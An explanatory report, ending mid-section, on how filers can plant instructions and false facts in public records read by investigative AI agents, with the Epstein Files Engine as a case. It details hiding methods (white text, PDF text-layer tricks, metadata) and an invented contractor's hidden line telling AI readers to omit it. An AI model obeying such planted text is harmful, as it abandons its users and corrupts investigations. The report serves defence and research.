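# Adversarial Content Planted in Public Records Read by Investigative AI Agents

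## Public records, the AI agents that read them, and what can be planted

Planted content in a public record is text or data that someone puts into an official file to mislead an AI system that will later read it. Journalists, auditors, regulators and courts have begun to use such systems on tax filings, court dockets, public comments and government datasets, which are often too large for people to read in full. Much of that material comes from the people and institutions under examination. A company can write instructions to the software that checks its invoices, and hidden instructions of this kind have already turned up in court filings. It can also file a false invoice and wait for the software to repeat the false information, which takes no technical skill.

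### Records, filers and custodians

A public record is a document or dataset that a public body receives, keeps or publishes, regardless of who wrote it. The filer is whoever submits content to the record, and the custodian is the body that keeps and publishes it. Some records, such as personal tax returns, are open only to officials.

The law also defines records broadly. The U.S. Code's *Definition of records* covers all recorded information "made or received by a Federal agency" under federal law or in connection with public business. The accompanying regulation, the eCFR's *How should agencies apply the statutory definition of Federal records?*, counts material as "received" whoever sent it, including private citizens, contractors and grantees. European rules are similar. The Council of Europe's *Opinion on the definition of "official documents"* (2025) interprets a treaty on access to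 information. Under that treaty, official documents can contain opinions as well as statements of fact, and they need not concern the responsibilities of the authority that holds them. A stranger's letter can therefore become an official document once an agency accepts and files it.

Courts use official custody to show where a document was kept. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, printed in the U.S. Code (2011), a party can authenticate a public record by showing that it comes from the office where such records are kept. The drafters' note in Justia's *Rule 902* calls this "proof of custody, without more."

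The existence of a public record does not establish that its contents are true. In *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics*, Judge Tashima (2018) held for a federal appeals court that judges may take notice of public records, but not of disputed facts in them. Investors had accused Orexigen, a drug company, of misleading them about a clinical trial. The company's defense included a transcript of its own investor call, which it had filed with the securities regulator. Tashima concluded that the transcript could establish that the call took place, but not what investors had learned from it. The lower court had taken judicial notice of three documents, and the appeals court fully approved only one, a patent application, and only for its filing date.

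Agencies that publish records sometimes warn that they may contain fakes. On January 30, 2026, the US Department of Justice published over three million pages about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in custody in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. The Department warned in its press release that the files "may include fake or falsely submitted images, documents or videos", because it had included everything relevant that the public had sent to the FBI. An earlier release had contained a forged letter in Epstein's name.

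### The Epstein Files Engine

An investigative agent is an AI system that searches and reads records over several steps to find or check facts about a person or institution. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes one that The New York Times built for the January release of the Epstein files. By the newsroom's count, the release held about three million PDF pages, 1.1 million emails, some 200,000 images and over a thousand audio and video recordings.

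The Engine searched three collections: the January files together with earlier Epstein-related releases, the Times's published articles, and a feed of headlines about Epstein from other news organisations. When a reporter typed a question, a language model translated it into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For a question about a named person, it wrote one query for pages containing the name or its variants, another for what the Times had already published, and a third for signs that competitors were working on the same story. The model then compiled the results into a report that cited the source documents.

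Before anyone asked a question, software extracted text from the pages, using optical character recognition (turning a picture of text into characters) where necessary. An image model cut out photographs embedded in the PDFs, and another model wrote captions for them, so some of the searchable text was written by AI.

The Times also wanted to filter out pages it had seen before. Its duplicate detector, Diff, scored each pair of pages for similarity of meaning and of appearance. For pages with both kinds of information, the combined score was (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) / 3, and pairs scoring 0.92 or more counted as duplicates. In a later check on 400 pairs, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that this cutoff caught 86% of real duplicates, but that only 28% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. Their sample query excludes flagged pages, so a page can be missing from an answer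 because it resembles another page. It seems possible in principle for a filer to exploit this by submitting a lookalike, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test it.

The Engine opened to reporters on February 9. By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked it 4,500 questions, and at least 20 of its reports had contributed to published stories. The developers told reporters not to trust statistical claims, to treat the reports as fallible, to verify findings against the cited documents, and to always add original reporting. Nguyen and colleagues describe the deployment but report no attack on the Engine and no test of whether one would succeed.

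Other newsrooms searched the same files with less autonomous tools. The Reuters Institute found that the BBC used a custom database, the Guardian used an in-house system called Giant, and the Miami Herald used Google's Pinpoint and a legal document platform. Interest in these tools extends beyond leaks and one-off releases. The Times has a second tool, Cheatsheet, that runs AI tasks over spreadsheets of public records and documents obtained under freedom of information law. Its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, describes training reporters to treat the outputs as "leads, not facts". One of the eight investigative journalists in Germany interviewed for *This could save us months of work* (Cifliku and Heuer, 2025) suggested using automation to search large registries for signs of corruption.

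### From submission to report

Planted content passes through six stages on its way to a finding.

| Stage | What happens | In the Epstein case |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | A filer gives content to a public body | Members of the public sent material to the FBI |
| Publication | The custodian releases the record | The Department of Justice posted the files |
| Extraction | Software turns the file into text that a model can read | The Times extracted page text and captioned images |
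| Retrieval | The system selects records or passages for a question | The Engine ran SQL queries on three collections |
| Reasoning | The model interprets and compares what it has retrieved | The Engine set the files against earlier coverage |
| Report | The agent gives its answer to a person | A reporter received a cited report to check |

Later stages of an agent's work do not necessarily correct errors made in earlier ones. In *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025) built a small investigative agent that runs on a laptop and tested it on two document collections, one of them 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen. The agent planned several lines of search, wrote an interim report on each, and merged those reports into a final brief. Errors in the interim reports passed unchanged into the brief. An automated judge screened the interim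 reports for relevance and coverage, but a false statement can score well on both. The model made these errors by accident, but a falsehood planted deliberately by a filer would probably get through at least as easily.

### Why a model can take data for a command

A language model receives its input as one continuous sequence of text. The developer's instructions, the reporter's question and the contents of a court exhibit are all part of that sequence, and the model answers by repeatedly predicting what comes next. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the system to approve the application. The recruiter regards the CV as data, but nothing inside the model enforces a distinction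 between data and instructions.

Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a fragment of SQL into a web form and the database would execute it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that it cannot run the input as a command. The telephone network also used to carry control signals on the same line as voices, and a caller with the right whistle could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that the solution was a new signalling system that carried the commands on a separate channel.

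Language models have no such separate channel. Developers instead label parts of the input, marking one passage as the user's request and another as the output of a tool, such as a fetched document. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation of why the labels fail. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify from a model's internal activity which label a piece of text carried. The training text was identical under every label, so the probes could learn only the label's effect. The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening that included some of the model's own reasoning. The probes gave the reasoning passages an 85%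 probability of being the model's reasoning with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text.

Style outweighed the label in that experiment, which used one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b. User-style text labelled as tool output produced a similar effect in other models. The confusion also affected behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured least confusion to 70% where they measured most. An investigative agent may therefore treat a sentence in a tax filing as a request from the reporter if the sentence is worded like one.

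David C doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem, and recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges. The practical advice is therefore to limit those privileges.

### Planted instructions and planted facts

Quillmere Paving, an invented road contractor, does work for a county. The PDF of its bid includes a line in white type on a white background that tells any AI reader to leave the company out of its findings. This line is a planted instruction, which is text in a record addressed to an AI reader and meant to change its behaviour. Security researchers call the technique indirect prompt injection. Quillmere also files a completion certificate for a road that it never resurfaced. The certificate contains a planted fact, which is a false or misleading statement or data entry that someone places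 in a record so that a reader will believe it.

An agent that obeys the white text has stopped working for its user, but one that repeats the certificate has done what its user asked, because it found the right document, read it correctly and cited it. Hagar and colleagues counted a claim as supported when a cited passage backed it up, and two of their models scored 98% and 100% on the golf-course documents. A claim based on Quillmere's certificate would also pass that test.

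The remedies therefore differ. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* sets the research goal of a model that can use information from untrusted text without letting the text change its goals or permissions. Such a model would ignore the white type but still accept the certificate as true. The Times's cautions divide similarly. Checking the cited page exposes a report that distorts it, but doesn't expose the false certificate, because the report matches it. To find out that the road is still full of potholes, a reporter has to go and look, or call someone who lives there.

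Planted content can be hidden or visible. A PDF's text layer, the machine-readable text stored in the file, can contain a false payment figure while the visible page shows the true one. An instruction can also appear in visible text on page 300 of an appendix that no person will open. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, Google DeepMind researchers have drawn a related distinction for web pages between traps that feed an agent hidden instructions and traps that use emotional or authoritative-sounding content to skew its reasoning. The second kind need not contain any outright falsehood, and it is probably the hardest to tell apart from the ordinary advocacy that legitimately fills court dockets and comment files.

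### Who plants, and what for

The person or institution being audited has the most obvious motive, and often has easy access because the law may require it to file records. It usually doesn't know what the investigator will ask, though that may matter less than one would expect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied a seller who controls only the content attached to its own product and cannot see the customer's private information or alter the product facts. In three simulated environments with GPT-5 as the customer's assistant, instructions in that content raised the share of cases in which the customer chose the seller's product by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points on average. The customers were also AI models, and choosing a product is quite different from auditing, but the seller's position is close to Quillmere's.

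An outsider is anyone else who can get material into the file, such as a business rival or a hoaxer with a tip for the FBI. The last possible source of planted content is the custodian, the agency that holds the record. It decides what to release and in what format, and it can alter a document's text layer after the filer submits it. Proof of custody doesn't protect against this, because the agency vouching for the record would be the one that tampered with it.

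On the open web, SecurityWeek reports in its account of the DeepMind work, attackers may want to promote products, steal data or spread information at scale. In public records, the investigation itself becomes a target. A planter might have any of four aims:

- To hide a finding. Quillmere's white text has this purpose. Citations are little help to the reporter here, since a missing finding has no citation to check.
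- To create a false finding, either in the planter's own favour or against somebody else.
- To discredit the investigator. The planter files something damaging but easy to disprove, waits for a newsroom or regulator to repeat it, and then produces the disproof.
- To steal data or misuse the agent's tools. How much this could achieve depends on what the agent can reach. The Engine's sample queries only read from collections of released documents, published articles and headlines, but the questions that reporters typed into it were confidential. An agent that can also send email or open a newsroom's private files would offer a planter a good deal more.

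## Who can write into a public record, and at what cost

Almost anyone can write into a comment docket, while a tax return is supposed to come from an identifiable taxpayer who signs it and can be prosecuted for false statements. Quillmere Paving, the invented road contractor, could put the same false sentence in its tax return, in the accounts it sends to a company register, or in a comment on a proposed highway rule. Each office would ask for different proof of identity, and each filing would have different readers.

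Courts and agencies set many of their own rules, so the entries below for dockets and complaint datasets describe the usual US federal practice.

| Record | Identity check | Free text and file types | Review before publication | Correction | Penalty for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal and corporate tax returns (US, open only to officials) | Taxpayer number and signature | Mostly figures, with some explanatory statements and PDF attachments | No publication; automatic checks on the figures | Amended return | Up to three years in prison for a wilfully false return |
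| Nonprofit returns (US Form 990) | Employer number and an officer's signature | Narrative sections on programmes and governance; structured data (XML) | Automatic format checks; most donor names come out | Amended return, with the original often still in circulation | Same as for other tax returns |
| Company register (UK) | Company number and authentication code | Names, addresses, and accounts with narrative notes | Checks on names; lighter checks on most other filings | New filing, or removal by the registrar or a court | A fine, or up to two years in prison for a knowing falsehood |
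| Securities filings (US) | Notarised application for access codes | Long narrative reports and exhibits, mostly web pages or plain text | Automatic checks on format and company numbers; staff read some filings, often afterwards | Amended filing beside the original | Civil penalties, repayment of profits, prison |
| Court dockets | Registered accounts for lawyers; many people without a lawyer can file on paper | Briefs and exhibits of almost any length, mostly PDF | Clerks check form | A judge can strike or seal a filing | Court sanctions; perjury charges for sworn statements |
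| Comment dockets | Often none | A comment box and attachments such as PDF or Word files | Some screening for duplicates, obscenity and personal data | The agency can take a comment down | In principle, up to five years in prison for lying to a federal agency |
| Complaint and self-report datasets | Contact details, which the agency may not verify | A narrative box, sometimes with attachments | Removal of personal data; little checking of the allegation | Depends on the agency; downloaded copies persist | In principle, the same federal offence |

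The criminal penalties mostly apply to false statements, so they cover planted facts better than planted instructions. An instruction to an AI reader to leave Quillmere out of its findings is neither true nor false. A prosecutor would probably have to treat it as concealment or obstruction, and it is unclear whether that would succeed. Prosecutors also have to identify the filer, which is difficult when a docket accepts anonymous comments.

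Corrections often leave the original in place. An organisation that amends a Form 990 adds a second document, and anyone who downloaded the first still has it. An investigative agent working from an old copy would miss the correction.

### Tax returns and the IRS

Personal and corporate tax returns in the US are confidential by law. Journalists see them only when a taxpayer releases one, a court admits one as evidence or somebody leaks one. The main exception is Form 990, the public annual return of tax-exempt organisations, which covers their finances, executive pay and activities. An instruction planted in a Form 990 could therefore reach a newsroom's agent, while one planted in an ordinary return would mostly reach the systems of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority.

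The fullest account of those systems is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report counted 126 active AI projects at the IRS in June 2025, up from the 10 that the agency listed in August 2022. Of the 126, 77 were still in development. The report also counted 43 projects on tax compliance and fraud, 18 of them in operation. These projects often analyse large volumes of tax returns or reports of suspected fraud. In most cases the software produces a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to open an audit or investigation.

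A planted instruction would probably not affect a model that only scores figures, because such a model doesn't process text as instructions. A filer who wants a low score has to change the figures. Text matters more in the IRS's document work. Four projects, all still in development in June 2025, extract data from scanned paper tax forms, and the procurement office has a tool that helps review contract records. Revenue agents, who carry out audits, can also use generative AI to draft document requests and audit reports, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026). The agents review and finish the drafts themselves. It is unclear whether these drafting tools read a taxpayer's letters and attachments, but if they do, a planted instruction could reach them that way.

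GAO found that the IRS's AI inventory was missing several tools contracted to help build criminal cases. The agency also has fewer people to check the software's recommendations. Money (2026) reports that the IRS has lost nearly a third of its audit staff, and that it opened 205,000 audits in fiscal year 2025, down from 335,000 in 2024. The agency's updated policy classes AI that influences audit decisions as "high-impact", which requires extra risk management. Money also describes a $1.8 million contract with Palantir, a data-analysis company, to test three models for selecting cases. It is unknown whether the IRS will continue with it.

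Danny Werfel, who led the IRS from 2023 to 2025, lists 20 risks for tax authorities in *A Risk Framework for the Use of AI in Tax Administration*, with a scenario and suggested controls for each. The tenth risk is prompt injection. In its scenario, a taxpayer sends a chatbot a query with embedded instructions, which cause it to bypass its topic restrictions and reveal information about how the authority detects evasion. The suggested controls include filtering the input, testing the system with simulated attacks before launch, and strictly limiting its output.

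Filed returns appear under another heading, adversarial manipulation. In that scenario, a fraud ring works out how an audit selection model behaves and keeps its false returns below the detection threshold. The false returns are planted facts adjusted for a machine reader. The register's scenario for AI agents is closer to a planted instruction, because a "crafted input" manipulates an agent that handles correspondence into sending penalty notices to thousands of taxpayers before a human reviewer catches it. Werfel recommends mandatory human approval for any such agent action that is irreversible or affects people's money or rights.

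The Tax Adviser article *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation* introduces a risk register that covers a tax authority's own use of AI. The register doesn't include tax returns with hidden instructions. Threats from taxpayers who misuse AI when filing may need a separate register. Hidden instructions don't fit neatly into either register, because they come from the taxpayer but work only if the authority's own software follows them.

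Nobody appears to have publicly documented a planted instruction in a tax filing. *PhantomLint* (2025), which describes a method for detecting hidden prompts, reports them in CVs, academic preprints, theses, a book chapter, blog posts and homepages. The closest cases in official records are in court filings, including one from Connecticut that Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* describes. The lack of documented tax cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because returns are confidential and a tax authority might not announce an attempt. The first case at the IRS may well come from a job applicant, since an IRS unit is developing a tool to review CVs and applicants were already hiding white text in CVs in 2023.

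### Code in company names

In 2016 Sam Pizzey registered a British company whose name resembled an SQL command for deleting a table called "Companies". It was a joke, and the command was deliberately wrong. In 2020 another founder registered a name that contained working code. Any website that displayed the name without precautions would load a script from an outside site and show a harmless alert. The Stack (2022) reports that the founder contacted the websites that had triggered the script, but few listed a contact for security problems.

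Companies House, the UK registrar, had to display names exactly as founders supplied them, and dozens of websites and databases copied its data. Its own pages were also vulnerable, according to Engadget's *Company made to change name that could be used for website hacks*. The founder agreed to rename the company "THAT COMPANY WHOSE NAME USED TO CONTAIN HTML SCRIPT TAGS LTD", and Companies House removed the old name even from scanned PDFs. Pizzey's company kept its name for longer, but Willison's *[NAME AVAILABLE ON REQUEST FROM COMPANIES HOUSE]* notes that by April 2025 the register showed only the phrase in that title instead.

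Since March 4, 2024, the *Companies Act 2006* has barred company names that contain computer code, though the relevant section doesn't define the term. The registrar can also choose a new name for an offending company and delete any reference to the old one (Better Regulation, *Registrar's power to change names containing computer code*). Other new powers cover names that facilitate fraud. A company that is directed to change its name and doesn't do so within 28 days commits an offence, according to Companies House's *Our new powers to challenge and change company names* (2024).

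The new rule protects databases and web browsers better than language models, because a planted instruction can consist of ordinary English words, which a registrar would not normally regard as computer code. Companies House's *Taking a responsible approach to company names* (2025) promises careful consideration of every application, but Pizzey doubted that staff could recognise a well-disguised name, and asked "how normal can I make a malicious company name look?" The notes to a company's accounts have much more room for planted text than its name does, and far fewer people read them.

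Someone planting content might also file in another company's name. Companies House normally requires the company's number and authentication code for a filing (Marjoribanks, 2026, *Companies House issues security statement regarding WebFiling security issue*). In October 2025, a software update introduced a flaw that may have let any logged-in user file accounts or change directors on another company's record. Companies House shut the service on March 13, 2026 to fix it (Companies House, 2026). The flaw did not allow changes to documents already on file, and by March 18 the registrar had received no reports of misuse. For about five months, though, a new document's presence on the official register was poor evidence of who had filed it.

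### False takeover bids for Avon and Fitbit

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes company filings in a database called EDGAR. Courthouse News, citing the SEC's complaint, reported that a firm calling itself PTG Capital Partners gained access to EDGAR on May 14, 2015, and filed an offer for Avon, the cosmetics company, the same day. The firm offered $18.75 a share, a premium of 181%. Fox Business' *SEC Sues Over Alleged Hoax Avon Buyout Bid* reported that Avon's shares rose 20%.

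The offer was false. The SEC (2015) traced the filing to an internet address in Sofia, Bulgaria, and accused a trader there, Nedko Nedev, of making about $5,000 in excess profits. It also alleged that a similarly named firm had made a false filing about Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory in 2012. In 2020 a court entered a default judgment ordering Nedev to pay a $470,000 penalty. Two companies that owned the brokerage accounts agreed to pay a combined $1 million without admitting the allegations. By then, the SEC (2020) had dropped its claims against the two firms named on the filings, because they were fictitious.

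The Fitbit hoax followed 18 months later. According to the SEC's (2017) complaint, Robert Murray, a mechanical engineer in Virginia, first studied the Avon case and another in which a trader allegedly made over $420,000 in less than half an hour. The SEC's complaints in those cases had discussed the internet addresses behind the false filings, and Murray used an address registered in California.

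On November 8, 2016, Murray applied for EDGAR credentials on behalf of ABM Capital, a sham company. The application named a real executive from an unrelated firm and carried a fake notary stamp. EDGAR issued the credentials that day. The next morning Murray spent $887 on options that would gain value if Fitbit's shares rose, then submitted a bid for Fitbit at $12.50 a share. EDGAR immediately rejected the bid because it had the wrong identification number for Fitbit. Murray submitted a corrected version five minutes later, and EDGAR accepted it.

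The filing became public almost a day later. News outlets reported the bid, and Fitbit's shares rose from $8.41 to about $9.28 in eleven minutes. Murray sold the options at a profit of $3,118. Later that day, Fitbit said it had received no such offer. Murray went to prison, and the SEC's *Mark E. Burns, Robert W. Murray* (2018) announced charges against an alleged accomplice.

EDGAR's automatic check caught the wrong company number but did not detect that the bidder was invented. Neither hoax involved AI, but the false bids could have misled an investigative agent, as Quillmere's false certificate could. The SEC has since tightened its log-in rules, which makes invented filers less likely but does little to stop real filers from lying.

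### Filings written for machine readers

Most companies that want to influence an AI reader can do so under their own names, because they write their own filings. They were adapting those filings to software well before ChatGPT. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and toned down language that algorithms would score as negative. The researchers estimated machine readership from automated downloads and ownership by investors equipped with AI.

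A company might also use fewer negative words because business is good. To help rule this out, Cao and colleagues examined what happened after two new tools appeared, since companies could hardly have tailored their wording to either tool before it existed. The tools were Loughran and McDonald's 2011 list of words that count as negative in finance and BERT, a language model available since 2018. The shift in wording was stronger where companies faced less risk of litigation, which suggests that they weighed the benefit of a better score against the chance of a lawsuit.

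Some companies now draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down bad news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), which gives no figure for how many do so. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, teaches a class in which students try to get more favourable answers from an AI model about a company's disclosure by moving paragraphs and whole sections without rewriting the content. This can work because some models are less likely to look at the middle of a long document. Another group of students then tries to undo the bias.

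Companies can also disclose less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* found that after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, companies whose disclosures received more AI processing reduced their voluntary disclosures. The paper attributes this partly to AI errors, which make deliberate omissions harder to recognise.

Some adaptation helps readers. USTP's *Study* found that companies with annual reports in HTML, the format of web pages, appeared in ChatGPT's answers three times as often as those that relied on PDFs, and that the answers were more accurate. An online agency, nexxar, helped run the study and may have a commercial interest in that result. At the other extreme, Turrin's *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack* describes a report about bank deposits with transparent text on its cover and ninth page. The text contained instructions for AI systems on what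 a summary should reflect about the publisher, RWA.io, which was apparently surprised to learn of it. The report was not a public filing, but a company could hide text in a filing the same way.

One test for manipulation is whether a person can see what the software sees. A web page and milder wording pass this test, and hidden text fails it. Reordering is harder to classify. Every word remains visible, but a company that moves a loss to the middle of its annual report because models tend to skip that part wants the same result as one that plants an instruction. It would be reasonable to call this manipulation, though a regulator would struggle to prove why the company chose that order.

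### Ease of planting and the chance of being read

Planted content can affect an agent only if it gets into a record and the agent reads it. Nobody appears to have measured how often agents read each type of record, so the ratings here are judgements.

| Record | Ease of planting | Chance that an agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and corporate tax returns | Easy in one's own return, risky in someone else's | Very low outside the tax authority; low but rising inside it |
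| Form 990 | Easy for the organisation, hard for outsiders | Moderate |
| Company register | Easy in accounts, harder in names | High for names and directors, lower for notes to accounts |
| Securities filings | Easy for listed companies; outsiders have managed it with false identities | Very high |
| Court dockets | Easy for a party to the case, harder for others | High in an active case |
| Comment dockets | Very easy for anyone | High where an agency or newsroom uses AI to sort comments |
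| Complaint and self-report datasets | Easy for anyone willing to invent a complaint | Moderate for the dataset, low for any single entry |

Demand for AI analysis is especially strong for securities filings. AlphaSense, a market intelligence company, uses AI to extract details from them for clients that include JP Morgan and Amazon, according to Bloomberg Government. Planting a crude instruction in a filing is risky because many people and programs examine each filing, the company's name is on it, and the SEC can sue. A listed company has more to gain from careful wording than from a crude instruction, since careful wording is harder to punish.

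A litigant knows that the other side will read a court filing, possibly with AI. The Connecticut litigant tried to exploit this with white text, which a person happened to notice. A nonprofit is less certain who will read its Form 990, but the structured format makes it easy for a newsroom to load thousands of returns into a database, including their narrative sections.

Comment dockets are the easiest records to write into, and a planter's main difficulty is getting one comment noticed among thousands. A single invented complaint in a large dataset is also hard to get noticed, unless a reporter asks about the company or product it names. Less prominent datasets may be more exposed. Pizzey told The Stack that much government data probably "has fewer eyes on it, and is easier to manipulate, than the companies register", and gave the UK's open-data site as an example. A newsroom that points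 an agent at such a dataset may be the first to read some of its entries closely.

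## How hidden text travels from a filed document to the model

Quillmere Paving's bid to the county, with its line of white type, takes four forms before the model answers: the page an official reads, the text software extracts from the file, the passages stored in an index, and the few passages the agent gives the model. Words can be added or lost at each step, and the reporter normally sees only the page and the answer.

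### The visible page and the text layer

A PDF viewer and a text extractor use different parts of the same file. The viewer draws shapes at specified positions. The extractor ignores the shapes and looks up which letter each character code stands for, usually in a table inside the file. Whoever makes the file can write anything in that table. The format separates drawing from extraction so that people can search and copy text in unusual fonts, and a related feature supports accessibility. But Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that the PDF standard does not require the drawn page and the extracted text to match.

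They confirmed 25 ways to make the two disagree, in four groups:

- Hidden text (11 techniques). The extractor returns words that the viewer doesn't show, for example because they are transparent, covered, tiny or off the page.
- Replaced text (3). The page shows one word and extraction returns another. In one illustration the page reads "SAFE" and the extracted text reads "FRAUD".
- Reordered text (3). A person reads a two-column layout across, but the extractor reads down one column and then the other, so a figure can end up beside the wrong name.
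- Font confusion (8). The file omits or muddles information about a font, and different extractors guess different letters.

A filter for hidden text would miss replaced, reordered and misread words, because nothing on the page is hidden. Each technique worked on at least one of 16 PDF tools. Adobe Acrobat extracted text that differed from what it displayed in 9 of the 25 cases, and Pdfium, Google Chrome's PDF software, did so in 22.

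Liu and Ming also gave one-page documents to seven commercial AI services, using models available in March 2026. Each document contained a false claim or answer that existed only in the extracted text. They counted a technique as working on a service if the false content appeared in the response in at least one of ten attempts. By that measure, 12 techniques worked on Gemini 3 and 21 on GPT-5.4, with the other services in between. Most of the successes were repeatable, and copies of the documents without the tricks never produced the false content in 1,260 runs. The hidden text contained ordinary claims, so the experiment does not show whether a model would obey a hidden instruction.

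The software that prepared the PDF for the model seems to have mattered more than the model itself. Of the 25 techniques, 21 worked on GPT-5.4, but only 17 worked when Liu and Ming reached the same model through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Three Anthropic models of quite different ability were all vulnerable to the same 15 techniques. None of the 25 worked on Gemini's web chat in documents of up to 80 pages, apparently because it read the pages as images. When the researchers put the same page at the end of a 120-page document, 21 techniques worked, and the user had no indication that anything had changed. Annual reports and court exhibits are often that long, so a newsroom that tests its tool on a short file could wrongly conclude that the tool is safe.

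### Where people put text that others won't see

A filer can hide text without understanding font tables. *PhantomLint* lists simpler methods, such as matching the text to the background colour, shrinking it to almost nothing, placing an image over it, or moving it outside the area the viewer displays. A filer can do the first two in an ordinary word processor.

Text can also sit outside the body of the document. Edson Alcântara, a Brazilian lawyer, describes several such places in *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais* (2026). They include the file's subject and keyword fields, form fields that don't appear on the page, image descriptions written for blind readers, and the reason-for-signing field in a digital signature. Alcântara notes that AI systems often give the model a file's metadata along with its text. One extractor in Liu and Ming's tests had safety filters that removed tiny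 text and switched-off layers, though most other kinds of hidden text got through. Alcântara therefore slightly overstates the problem when he writes that extractors mix visible and hidden content indiscriminately.

Words inside a photograph or scan enter the text layer only after optical character recognition (OCR) software reads the picture. A tool that reads only the text layer will therefore miss an instruction in a photographed letter, while one that reads only the picture will miss white type on a white page. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) reports that fonts, colours and resolution can affect what OCR returns. The Epstein Files Engine could also search its machine-written captions, so words on a sign in a photograph could in principle become searchable text.

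Spreadsheets and other data files can hide a lot of text, even though they have no separate text layer. A cell may hold several paragraphs of a complaint but show only the first few words on screen. A reporter scrolling through 10,000 rows won't open every cell, but software that processes the column reads each one in full.

### What survives scanning, conversion and republication

| Where the planted text is | Extraction from the original file | Printing and scanning |
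|---|---|---|
| White, tiny, covered or off-page text | Usually passes through, though some tools filter it | Lost |
| A false letter table behind normal-looking words | Depends on the extractor | Lost, because OCR reads the visible words |
| Metadata and hidden form fields | Depends on what the tool collects | Lost |
| Words inside an image | Missed without OCR or an image model | Survives if legible |
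| A long cell in a data file | Passes through in full | Only the printed part survives |
| Ordinary visible text | Passes through | Survives, with some misread letters |

Scanning can badly damage even visible text. One released Epstein email contained an attachment encoded as 76 pages of characters. According to NeoSmart's *Recreating uncensored Epstein PDFs from raw encoded attachments*, the Justice Department published a scanned printout with poor OCR, so nobody could simply copy the characters and rebuild the attachment. An instruction in plain English would probably survive scanning better, since a language model can usually work out a word with one wrong letter.

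OCR normally adds a new, invisible text layer to a scanned record. *Redaction Text Layer Forensic Analysis* (2026), from an independent project on the Epstein files, checked two PDFs for readable text behind black bars and found only garbled OCR stored invisibly behind the scanned image. Alcântara sees no legitimate use for this invisible setting in legal text. That may be right for a typed petition, but by that standard almost any searchable scan would look suspicious.

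The same release shows that hidden text can get past a custodian. Drawing a black bar over a sentence leaves the text in the file, where anyone can select and copy it, as Daring Fireball's *Trump Justice Department Dopes Made the Rookiest of Rookie Mistakes* (2025) explains. *Defective Redactions in DOJ Court Filing Archive*, from the same independent project, reports that about 12,000 court filings from Epstein-related cases had this fault between December 2025 and February 2026. The Department then replaced them with page images and fresh OCR text. An agency that overlooks the text under its own black bars would probably also overlook a litigant's white type, though converting the pages to images would have removed both.

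Conversion to plain text is worse for the investigator because it keeps the planted words but discards their colour, size and position. Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that many systems inspect a document only after conversion, when the evidence that a sentence was hidden is gone.

Republication can then separate the text from the page. 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files* describes a site that offers only OCR transcripts, some of them gibberish, and the filenames users need to find the originals. A public chat tool, theepsteinfiles.pages.dev, takes its text from a Hugging Face dataset that aggregates earlier releases, but its citations link to the Justice Department's PDFs. If the Department has replaced a PDF since someone copied its text, a reader who follows the link could find a page without the words the model read.

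A planted instruction can also be visible. *O Fenômeno do Prompt Oculto como Nova Modalidade de Litigância de Má-Fé* (2026), from the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais state courts in Brazil, warns judges to look for hidden prompts in places including image captions, bibliographies, technical sections and the end of long documents, where ordinary black type may go unread. Visible text survives printing, and its author can claim it was meant for people. White type is harder to explain away, and an agent that reads page images won't see it.

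### Why a planted passage must first be retrieved

An investigative agent can't give a model three million pages at once, so it has to select passages, and many systems do this by similarity of meaning. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question the same way, and the system fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The chat tool at theepsteinfiles.pages.dev searches the Epstein files this way.

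This is a problem for Quillmere. A reporter might ask which contractors billed the county for roads they never resurfaced, and an instruction for AI readers to leave a company out of their findings has little to do with that question. The instruction may still reach the model if it shares a passage with relevant text, but on its own it would probably rank far below thousands of genuine passages. Quillmere's false completion certificate doesn't have this problem because it is about the road.

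Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how serious this obstacle is and how cheaply an attacker can remove it. They took 100 questions from each of 11 standard test collections, which held between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each question, they added one malicious item to the collection and ran a search that returned five results. An ordinary planted instruction never appeared among those results.

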